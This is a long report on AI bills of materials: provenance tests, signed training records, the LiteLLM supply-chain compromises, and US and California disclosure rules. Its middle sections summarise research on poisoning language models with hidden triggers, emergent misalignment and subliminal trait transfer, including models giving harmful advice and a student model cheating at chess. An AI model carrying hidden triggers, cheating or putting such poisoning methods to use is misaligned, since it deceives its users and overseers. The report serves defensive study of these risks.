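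If a model was built from several others, a test that names only the closest parent will miss the rest. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that returns a set of likely parents, which should contain all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. This would suit merged models, but it can only find parents that the tester included as candidates.

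A distinctive skill can sometimes reveal which model another was built from. Zhang and Goldstein describe how critics linked a model called Llama3-V to one in the MiniCPM series by asking about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which few developers would have taught a model to read. Such evidence is persuasive, but testers need to know an unusual question to ask. Zhang and Goldstein warn that models of different origins now often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

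### Testing whether a model trained on a given text

None of these tests can identify a training dataset. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. After training, the models that shared starting weights had clearly related weights, but those that shared only a dataset did not.

Testers usually check a declared dataset with membership inference, which measures how well the model predicts each successive word of a text. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than other text, so an unusually good prediction suggests that the developer trained the model on that text. A publisher might run this test on its own articles, or a customer might use it to check whether Brackwater trained on an embarrassing dataset that it didn't declare.

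Critics object that the tester has no sound way to decide what counts as unusual. A model may predict an article well because the writing is conventional, or because other websites quote it at length. The right comparison would be with the same model trained without the article. Nikolić and colleagues note that estimating this can require training extra models with and without the data, which would be too expensive for a large commercial model. Testers often use newer articles instead, since the model cannot have seen them. But those also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the test may only be distinguishing old articles from new ones. Without a reliable estimate of how often the test produces false accusations, a high score cannot prove that a developer used a particular text. A low score doesn't rule it out either, because a model may retain almost nothing of a page it saw once.

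Newer methods avoid this problem by using something that was deliberately randomized. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the observation that models retain texts from late in training better than earlier ones. Suppose Rookery shuffled its training documents before training Corvid. If TicketMate's model predicts the late documents better than the early ones, it probably inherited this pattern from Corvid, because an independently trained model's predictions would be unrelated to Rookery's random order. Rookery can calculate exactly how likely the pattern is to arise by chance.

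This shows that a model descends from Rookery's training run, but not whether an unrelated developer used a given text. It also requires the order of the training data, which companies may not want to disclose. The researchers suggest that a developer could release only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. They acknowledge that the tests are expensive, because they need either a lot of text from the suspect model or several newly trained models.

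A dataset's creator could use randomness in a similar way. Before publishing OpenHelp QA, its creator could generate 1,000 random codes, hide one in the dataset and keep the others secret. If a model later predicted the published code better than any of the other 999, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 1,000. The test works only if the dataset was marked before the model was trained on it, so it is too late to use it on the data already in today's models. The model must also have memorised the code, and a developer who noticed the code could remove it.

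### Records made during training

A record made while training takes place avoids much of this detective work. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype platform that trains models on developers' behalf and writes the AI BOM itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings. The platform then:

1. runs the training in an isolated environment that the developer cannot enter;
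2. hashes the dataset, the starting model, the finished model and the logs;
3. links these hashes in a signed record of what went in and what came out;
4. produces a signed AI BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to that record.

Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the signatures, and anyone with one of the files can check its hash. If Brackwater trained on such a platform, a customer could compare the hash of the starting model with the hash of Rookery's public file. A match would show that Brackwater began with Corvid, which the hash in an ordinary AI BOM cannot show.

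The record took about the same time to produce however long the training lasted:

| Passes through the data | Training time | Time to make the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 25 | 58.5 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 100 | 230.8 seconds | 0.38 seconds |

The extra time was about 3% of the shortest job and under 0.2% of the longest. These were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card, and hashing takes longer for larger files. For a large language model, hashing would probably still be a tiny part of the total time.

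The greater drawback is that developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype also supports only certain simple tasks in one machine-learning library. AI laboratories constantly write new training code, so few would accept these restrictions without a strong reason.

Customers also have to trust the platform's operator and the security of its signing key. A hash identifies a dataset file exactly but doesn't show who wrote the contents, whether the developer had the right to use them, or whether someone poisoned them. The record doesn't show how the starting model was made either, so Brackwater could fine-tune Corvid on its own computers, upload the result as "Brackwater base model" and receive a valid record of the final stage. The researchers leave it to future work to link the records of successive stages into a full lineage.

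Secure hardware can reduce the need to trust the operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, which uses Intel processors with a protected area of memory. The processor isolates the work there from the rest of the machine and signs a statement about the software running in it. Atlas records the steps of training and use in a log meant to be tamper-proof, and gives the model's users signed evidence of those steps. In principle, this could let developers run more of their own code, because the signed statement would show which code ran.

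Atlas requires particular hardware, and its users have to trust the chip's maker and design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the protected areas of such chips. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite hardware expense as a drawback but give no figures for how much Atlas slows training, so readers cannot compare that slowdown with the fraction of a second for their own method.

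Another way to check a record is to repeat the work it describes. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues tried this with a small cancer prediction model in a simulated research environment and reported 98.7% reproducibility (*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, 2026). A hospital could perhaps rerun a model that small, but no customer could repeat the training of a leading language model.

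### Hosted models

Customers of a hosted model cannot hash or compare its weights because they have no access to them. When an SBOM author cannot access a component's file, CISA says to mark the hash as unknown.

Output tests still work in principle, but a hosted product often adds hidden instructions and filters around its model, which could change the answers enough to obscure a match. The tester also needs plausible base models to compare with the hosted model, and companies do not always reveal that they built on someone else's model.

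Even a successful test applies only to the day it took place. A provider can replace the model behind a service without changing its name or telling anyone. A customer could send the same few hundred prompts every week and watch for a sudden change in the answers. This would reveal many replacements, but not what the new model was or whether it came from the same base. Small differences would be hard to interpret, because some services vary their answers to identical prompts.

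CISA's 2026 guidance leaves this problem unresolved for all cloud software. It acknowledges that online services change so often that a new SBOM for each version might overwhelm both provider and customer. It suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots automatically, but it does not specify how often providers should make them, and it leaves possible extra fields for later work. OMB's footnote on cloud contracts does not settle how often to update the list either.

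For models, a provider could at least publish a signed hash of the weights in use and add a new entry whenever the weights change. Customers could then see if the model they tested in March had been replaced by June. They could not check the hash against a file, so they would have to trust the provider to publish the right one, unless secure hardware tied it to the model that produced each answer.

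## Experiments on whether a component list reveals a model's flaws

Even if every entry in an AI BOM is true, a buyer still has to judge from the entries whether the product is safe to use. Searching the list for components with published flaws works for much of an AI system, as it does for ordinary software. It works less well for training data and weights, because researchers have produced badly behaved models from datasets that look harmless.

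### Libraries, packages and file formats

If someone finds a flaw in vLLM, a TicketMate customer can match the CVE record against the AI BOM, as for any other library. Radanliev and colleagues automated this step for the libraries in their cancer prediction workflow, using two public databases of flaws. They reported a match precision of 96.2%, but precision doesn't measure how many flaws the tool missed.

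A list can also help when attackers tamper with a package. LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program call more than 100 AI services through one interface, and many companies also run it as a server that stores their keys to those services. On 21 October 2026 an attacker released a version, 1.107.0, that stole passwords and keys. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that it stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that the security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. LiteLLM traced the attack to a key it had accidentally exposed in May and never revoked.

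A company could have searched its stored component lists for LiteLLM version 1.107.0, but only a list made while that version was installed would have included it. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the maintainers' report, explains that the attack affected people who installed the package from PyPI without specifying a version between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC, and those who ran certain ready-made images, including one labelled "latest", between 11:46 and 14:20. A list from the previous day would have shown a safe version. A list from the following day might have shown one too, after a hurried repair, even though users had to delete a malicious file before reinstalling and then replace every secret the machine could reach.

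Other safeguards in an SBOM would have helped even less. LiteLLM's official release system built and signed the malicious version, so the signature was valid and the hash matched the official file. A notice that a product never calls LiteLLM would also have been misleading. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker used Python's startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. According to an analysis cited in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), the malware therefore ran even in programs that never used the library.

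It was the second attack on LiteLLM that year. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes how, in the first attack in March, the library's build system automatically installed a compromised version of the SBOM tool Trivy. The attackers used it to put malicious code into two LiteLLM releases. Customers could have searched their component lists for those releases, but probably not for Trivy, because it was only a build tool.

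Model files can also carry malicious code. Developers often save PyTorch models in a Python format called pickle, which can run instructions when a program loads the file. An alternative format, Safetensors, does not allow this. A buyer whose AI BOM gives the file format can refuse all pickle files without waiting for anyone to report a flaw. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues tested such a rule with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025). Their software blocked one file because of its unsafe format, and another because its hash no longer matched after the researchers changed a single byte.

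The same team, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, had earlier designed a detailed AI BOM and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They found that a complete AI BOM did not let them understand a model's security. It could list a system's components, but not how they interacted to create a vulnerability.

### Poisoned documents in a training dataset

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as responding badly to a particular phrase. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, the largest models seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

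Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a trigger phrase.

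The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, even though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data instead, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

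The experiment has limits. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a subtler one might take more documents to produce. The researchers did not test whether the trigger would still work after the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. The largest model they tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Even so, the result matters to anyone reading a dataset entry, because they cannot tell from a hash of Rookery's collection of web pages that an attacker wrote 250 of them. The hash becomes useful only after somebody finds those pages and announces which collections contain them.

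A missing entry is less reassuring for data than for libraries, because datasets are often made from other datasets. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset that includes it. If a developer listed only Dolma in an AI BOM, a buyer who heard about tampering on Wikipedia and searched the list for "Wikipedia" would find nothing. CISA's rule on transitive dependencies solves this for libraries. For datasets, someone would have to record the sources of every collection, and the search would still miss text copied from one website to another.

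### Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misbehaviour

An attacker hides something in a poisoned dataset. In other experiments, the whole dataset was openly about one subject, but training on it changed the model's behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

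Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers caused misalignment whichever subject they covered, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

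A buyer who saw the entry "car maintenance questions, 6,000 items" would have no reason to expect this. Reading the dataset would help only if the reader knew enough about cars to spot the subtle mistakes and knew that such mistakes can affect a model's answers about money.

Nor does a bad dataset always produce a bad model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside each dataset's own. Their score measures how far a model moved from its original rate of misbehaviour towards the worst possible rate:

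score = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Averaged over all the datasets, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Part of the highest score may reflect a general loss of ability. The lowest may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. The researchers also trained each combination only once. But differences this large suggest that a dataset entry reveals little about a model's flaws without the base model and the training method.

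The form of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, while artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. An entry that gives only a dataset's subject omits its form.

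Li and colleagues also found that the effect is partly predictable. They measured the distance between the base model's internal activity when it processed a test question and when it processed the training data. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). This is a reason to disclose the base model and the dataset together, but the prediction requires the training text itself, not just the dataset's name.

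### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. A careful reader could in principle find insecure code or wrong advice in a dataset, but not a trait passed on this way. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A second model, the student, trained on the rest and often picked up the same preference, although it never saw the instruction or the animal's name.

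In later experiments, student models acquired more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another test, the team steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training.

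In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative tokens, not just from the numbers it chose. A published text dataset would not contain those probabilities. But ordinary text was enough to transfer a skill. After a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Researchers dispute how common the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights. They concluded that it was a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats.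 A fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with the smallest adapter did so 87% of the time. But full retraining did transfer the preference when they supplied far more data.

The dispute matters little in practice to a buyer, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models. But it shows that two companies could train the same base model on the same file and get different results, so a buyer could not tell from a component list whether a product was affected, even if the list identified the file exactly.

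### What the base and teacher models can tell a buyer

A list that names a model's base could still help reveal flaws, because Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models made from the same base but not between unrelated ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for number sequences exchanged between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that had a preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

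If this were a firm rule, a list of models would provide information that a list of datasets doesn't. Suppose the answers in OpenHelp QA came from another company's fine-tune of Corvid-8B, and researchers later found a hidden behaviour in that fine-tune. Brackwater would have good reason to test TicketMate, because it also descends from Corvid. A company that had used the same dataset on an unrelated base model could worry less. To tell these cases apart, a buyer needs to know which model generated the data, and what that model and the product were each made from.

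Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the rule has exceptions. They trained student models on number sequences from teacher models that differed from the students in various ways, and compared each group with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
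|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was usually rare and weak, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. Most of the detailed tests used models with only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfers between different models in that family often came after training long enough to degrade the student's language ability.

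The shared base mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, a common form of distillation. With this method, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some that paired different Qwen generations. In a related experiment, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Feng and colleagues add that preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary written answers, but a person or another model reading those answers can often find faint traces.

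A matching base model is therefore a reason to test a product first, but a product with a different base model may still have a problem. An AI BOM would help most if it named every teacher model, including those from other model families, and recorded whether the student model learned from the teacher's text or its output probabilities.

The base-model entry has another use if the buyer can get the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the base model to help examine the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, and identifies traits the model has picked up from those changes. This does not require the training data, but someone who doesn't know the base model cannot separate the changes from the rest of the weights.

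### What a database of model flaws would need

All of this helps a buyer only if people who find flaws in models have somewhere to report them. CVE works well for the software around a model, and AI BOM tools can already use it. Radanliev and colleagues describe efforts to connect AI BOMs with VEX notices for "model frameworks, runtime libraries, and acceleration stacks", which are all software. ATLAS, a catalogue from the non-profit MITRE, covers attacks on models themselves. Nathanson and colleagues used it to sort 22 threats, including poisoned data and hidden triggers. But ATLAS classifies methods of attack, so a buyer can't use it to look up whether Corvid-8B 1.1 has a hidden trigger.

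Someone could put "Corvid-8B" and "1.1" into the product and version fields of a CVE record, but the rest of the record would be harder to fill in.

| | Flaw in Log4j | Hidden trigger in Corvid-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected | A range of versions of log4j-core | Particular weights, with a hash for each published copy |
| How to confirm it | Check the version | Run a test with stated prompts and settings |
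| What else may be affected | Products that contain the library | Fine-tunes, merged models and models trained on Corvid's outputs |
| How to fix it | Install a repaired version | Retrain the model, filter its answers or replace it |

The test is the hardest part because a model may misbehave in only one answer out of five. Domingues and colleagues note that the measured rate of misbehavior depends on the questions, the model used as a judge and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. In their study, models trained on insecure code scored zero on a popular set of eight questions, even though the longer test showed a clear increase in discrimination.

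Small changes to the prompt can also hide a trait. Nief and colleagues gave a student model a preference for wolves and asked it about animals. It mentioned the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standard opening instruction used in training, and in 12.9% when it didn't. A record would have to include such details, or two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

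Publishing the details is risky because anyone who reads a trigger phrase can use it. Disclosing a software flaw carries the same risk, but a maintainer can often release a fix along with the warning. Rookery could publish new weights, but it could not fix the copies that other people had already fine-tuned.

### Whether a flaw survives fine-tuning

A database would also have to account for models derived from other models. Brackwater changes Corvid by fine-tuning it, unlike a developer who includes a library in a product unchanged, so a flaw in Corvid may weaken, disappear or stay the same.

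Some flaws seem easy to remove. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, then trained it on harmless examples. After about 200 examples, their tests no longer found any misalignment. Souly and colleagues found that a planted trigger that made a model switch languages slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can be superficial. They also started with models trained on insecure code, then trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests, but gave misaligned answers again when asked to respond in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original training data.

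Mixing the data had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of those in the coding format. This is probably because training on ordinary conversation corrects a model's behaviour there but has much less effect on situations that the new examples don't contain. Brackwater's 40,000 support replies would probably not include a rare trigger phrase, so training on them might leave the trigger in place.

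There is little evidence on whether triggers planted during a model's original training survive later safety training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings as inconclusive. One study found that such triggers did survive, but it used models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that triggers lasted better in larger models, but those triggers were planted at a later stage.

A record for Corvid should therefore mark fine-tunes as "under investigation", a status VEX already has, rather than marking them all as affected or all as safe. A supplier can replace that status once it has run the published test on its own model. Brackwater is better placed to do this than its customers, because it has the weights and knows which prompts and settings TicketMate uses.

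## Cases in which AI developers were asked or required to disclose

A customer who hears about a trigger in Corvid can ask Brackwater to test TicketMate only if they know that TicketMate was made from Corvid. Developers often don't publish such facts, so several public bodies have tried to obtain them. The US Army wanted AI BOMs from its contractors, California and the European Union passed laws on training data, and GSA, the federal purchasing agency, wrote a contract clause for AI. So far, these bodies have mostly received general descriptions.

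### The Army's AI BOM and the "summary card"

In 2023 the Army began to consider requiring an AI BOM from companies that sold it AI, because officials worried about poisoned data and hidden triggers. It then asked industry how to produce such lists automatically. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, a reply from a security company, gives the three parts of the proposed document:

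- an SBOM of the components used to build and validate the model;
- a description of the model's properties, architecture, training data, training settings and intended use;
- a record of the lineage of the training data.

The law firm Wiley's *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials* (2023) described a more intrusive plan, in which companies would have had to turn over their data and algorithms so that Army experts could look for weak points. Wiley thought contractors might reasonably fear that the Army would reverse-engineer their products or that a competitor would get hold of them.

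Asking developers to name a dataset is very different from asking them to hand it over. Nobody could rebuild a model from only a list of what went into it, although a rival might save time by reading one. The Army was still collecting ideas, so some contractors may have been objecting to a plan it never adopted. But even the milder request would have covered training settings and data sources, which many developers keep secret.

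Young Bang, the acquisition official who led the effort, called the AI BOM "critical" in August 2023. On 22 April 2024 he dropped it. The Army would instead ask for an "AI summary card", which he compared to a baseball card. Demarest reported for the defence news site C4ISRNET that the card would give a few statistics about the algorithm and describe its purpose. Bang thought companies would find this less threatening to their intellectual property.

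At the same briefing, Bharat Patel, a project lead, said the Army wanted to know "how was that original model trained, who touched that model", and whether anyone could have poisoned it. A card with performance figures and intended uses would include none of this information, so the Army had given up the part of the AI BOM that dealt with its own security concern.

The Army had little leverage. Breaking Defense quoted Bang as saying that industry would develop algorithms "better than us", and the Army wanted to adopt many of them. Contractors knew they could refuse, whereas a company that refuses to give FDA an SBOM cannot sell its device. Four months later the Army did require SBOMs for software. Companies probably had less to lose from listing libraries, many of which anyone can download, than from describing how they trained a model.

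The Army had another plan for finding compromised models. Under Project Linchpin, its programme for developing and running AI, it would bring outside models into an environment it controlled and test or retrain them there. Testing requires less cooperation from developers, but a tester who doesn't know a trigger phrase may never type it. Trail of Bits thought the Army would need both testing and a list, because a list cannot record everything that happens in training. For example, an attacker can poison a model by controlling the order in which it receives its training data, even if the list of data is correct.

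### Later defence proposals

Congress returned to the idea in the statement explaining the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Lawmakers wrote that SBOM policies "should also apply, where feasible, to AI systems" that the Defense Department uses, develops or acquires. The statement records what lawmakers intended but, unlike the act, does not bind the department, and "where feasible" gives officials wide discretion.

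Sean Courtney, a Navy officer, proposed a way to carry this out. The AI BOM in Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, has seven parts:

1. a model card that states whether the developer started from an existing model;
2. a data card for the training and test data;
3. a record of how the developer produced the model, including intermediate versions;
4. a list of all base models and other third-party weights, with their licences and origins;
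5. a list of software libraries;
6. the results of attempts to attack the model;
7. the government's rights in each component.

A buyer would have learned from the fourth part about Corvid, which the Army's 2023 outline mentioned only indirectly, if at all. Courtney considers it particularly important because some publicly available models have licences that prohibit government or commercial use.

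Courtney also argues that passing an AI BOM along with a model would let one military service reuse some of another's evaluation work. The Navy currently evaluates a model from the beginning even if the Air Force has already approved it, and approval to run software on a service's network routinely takes three to six months. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it to make new models available within 30 days of their public release.

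This may persuade officials who care more about speed than about supply chains. However, Hegseth's memorandum also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. If an AI BOM rule were only department policy, a vendor that refused to comply could ask for a waiver, and an office in a hurry would have reason to support the request. Courtney expects some vendors to resist the demands for transparency and data rights. He does not estimate what the whole plan would cost.

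### GSA's contract clause

Civilian agencies buy much of their commercial software through standing contracts that GSA runs. On 6 March 2026 GSA published a draft clause on AI for those contracts. The clause would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform the work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's new draft AI procurement clause could mean* (2026). It would also have barred them from using AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. This ban would have covered parts taken from foreign open-source models, so contractors would have needed to know what their models were built from in order to comply.

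GSA revised the draft in June and received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open model might never see government data and could not fulfil duties passed down to it. A contractors' coalition said its members could not compel commercial providers to disclose as much about a model's intermediate steps as the clause required.

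This objection is sound for the contents of Corvid's training data, which Brackwater cannot obtain, but weak for the name of the base model, which Brackwater knows. A clause limited to what the contractor knows would have answered the objection and still required disclosure of the model's name.

GSA issued the final version at the end of September, effective 19 October, as a class deviation. This is a departure from its usual purchasing rules that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. It generally does not cover tools that contractors use internally.

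Contractors demonstrate compliance through subcontract terms, attestations from subcontractors and records of their own checks, none of which is a component list, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government is again relying on suppliers' statements, as OMB did for software in 2022. A contractor must also report within seven days any material change that increases bias in the model's output, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. A provider that replaced the base model and saw no such effect would apparently not have to report the replacement on that ground.

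Under one change, contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and datasets. Models with only public weights do not get this exception. GSA has therefore given developers a commercial reason to publish their training data, whereas most disclosure rules rely only on penalties. Few developers are likely to qualify soon, because those who release their weights rarely release the data too.

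In another proposal, from October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This could reveal some facts about models that generate training data, but it would not fill the gap because the proposal covers AI's part in the research rather than the components of a product.

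### California's twelve questions about training data

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their own websites since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022 that the public in California can use, including free ones. The summary must address twelve topics, which California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* sets out:

| Subject | What the developer must state |
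|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Contents | How many data points they contain, in ranges if necessary; what types of data; how the data serve the system's purpose |
| Legal status | Whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information |
| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
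| Dates | When the developer collected the data and first used them |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any |

No topic covers the base model, and a developer that used synthetic data need not name the model that generated it. The law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's system, including by fine-tuning, so Brackwater would have to describe Past Replies and OpenHelp QA if it offered TicketMate to the public in California. Since the statute concerns data that "the developer" used, Brackwater could probably leave out Corvid's training data, and perhaps Corvid itself. The law exempts systems made only for federal defence or national security, so it would not have helped the Army either.

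OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its public systems in fewer than 300 words. It names no datasets and describes the sources only as "publicly available data", data accessed through partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens". Some of the data "may be protected by copyright", and some may include personal information.

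This gives readers almost nothing to distinguish one OpenAI model from another, or OpenAI from a competitor. Other companies had reason to copy it. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to show what compliance looked like. By late January, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described both companies' filings as broad and lacking details about particular datasets.

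Smaller developers did not necessarily say more about sources. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers the statute's topics under separate headings. Under "Sources and Owners", it lists public, licensed and proprietary data, including datasets made with "synthetic distilled data". Distillation requires a teacher model, but that section does not name one. A customer worried about traits passing from teacher to student would want to know which model was used.

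It is undecided whether such summaries satisfy the law. The statute requires a "high-level summary", which favours the companies, but also "the sources or owners of the datasets", which is hard to reconcile with a phrase like "publicly available data". The act has no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that the state would probably sue under its general law against unfair competition, and that its Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty. If the state sued over a vague summary, the court's ruling would matter more than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has posted.

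### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the duty began. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because it forces xAI to speak, is too vague to follow, and would take xAI's property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets.

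In January 2026 xAI asked the court to block the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show how Bernal reached that result on free speech:

1. The summaries are probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing between AI products.
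2. Courts generally let governments regulate commercial speech if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.
3. The state has such an interest, since some consumers can use the information. Bernal's example is a person who wants to know whether a model has learned from certain medical data.
4. xAI had therefore not shown that it was likely to win.

Bernal responded to the vagueness claim by noting that xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" in its own complaint. The statute's list of topics also made "high-level summary" clearer than the phrase alone. The taking claim also failed, partly because the company argued in general terms. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

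The decision falls short of a full victory for the law. Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech, and that evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The vaguer the summaries California accepts, the more easily xAI can argue that they serve no substantial interest, but demanding more detail would strengthen the argument about trade secrets.

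xAI also asked whether a developer must describe the data behind a system that it licenses or adapts from another company. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not claimed to have such a system. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, companies that build on other companies' models can choose the narrower reading, under which they don't have to describe that data.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that the duty to disclose remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a decision for the state would leave the main claims unresolved. xAI has meanwhile posted a summary that describes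 its data in broad categories.

### The EU AI Act

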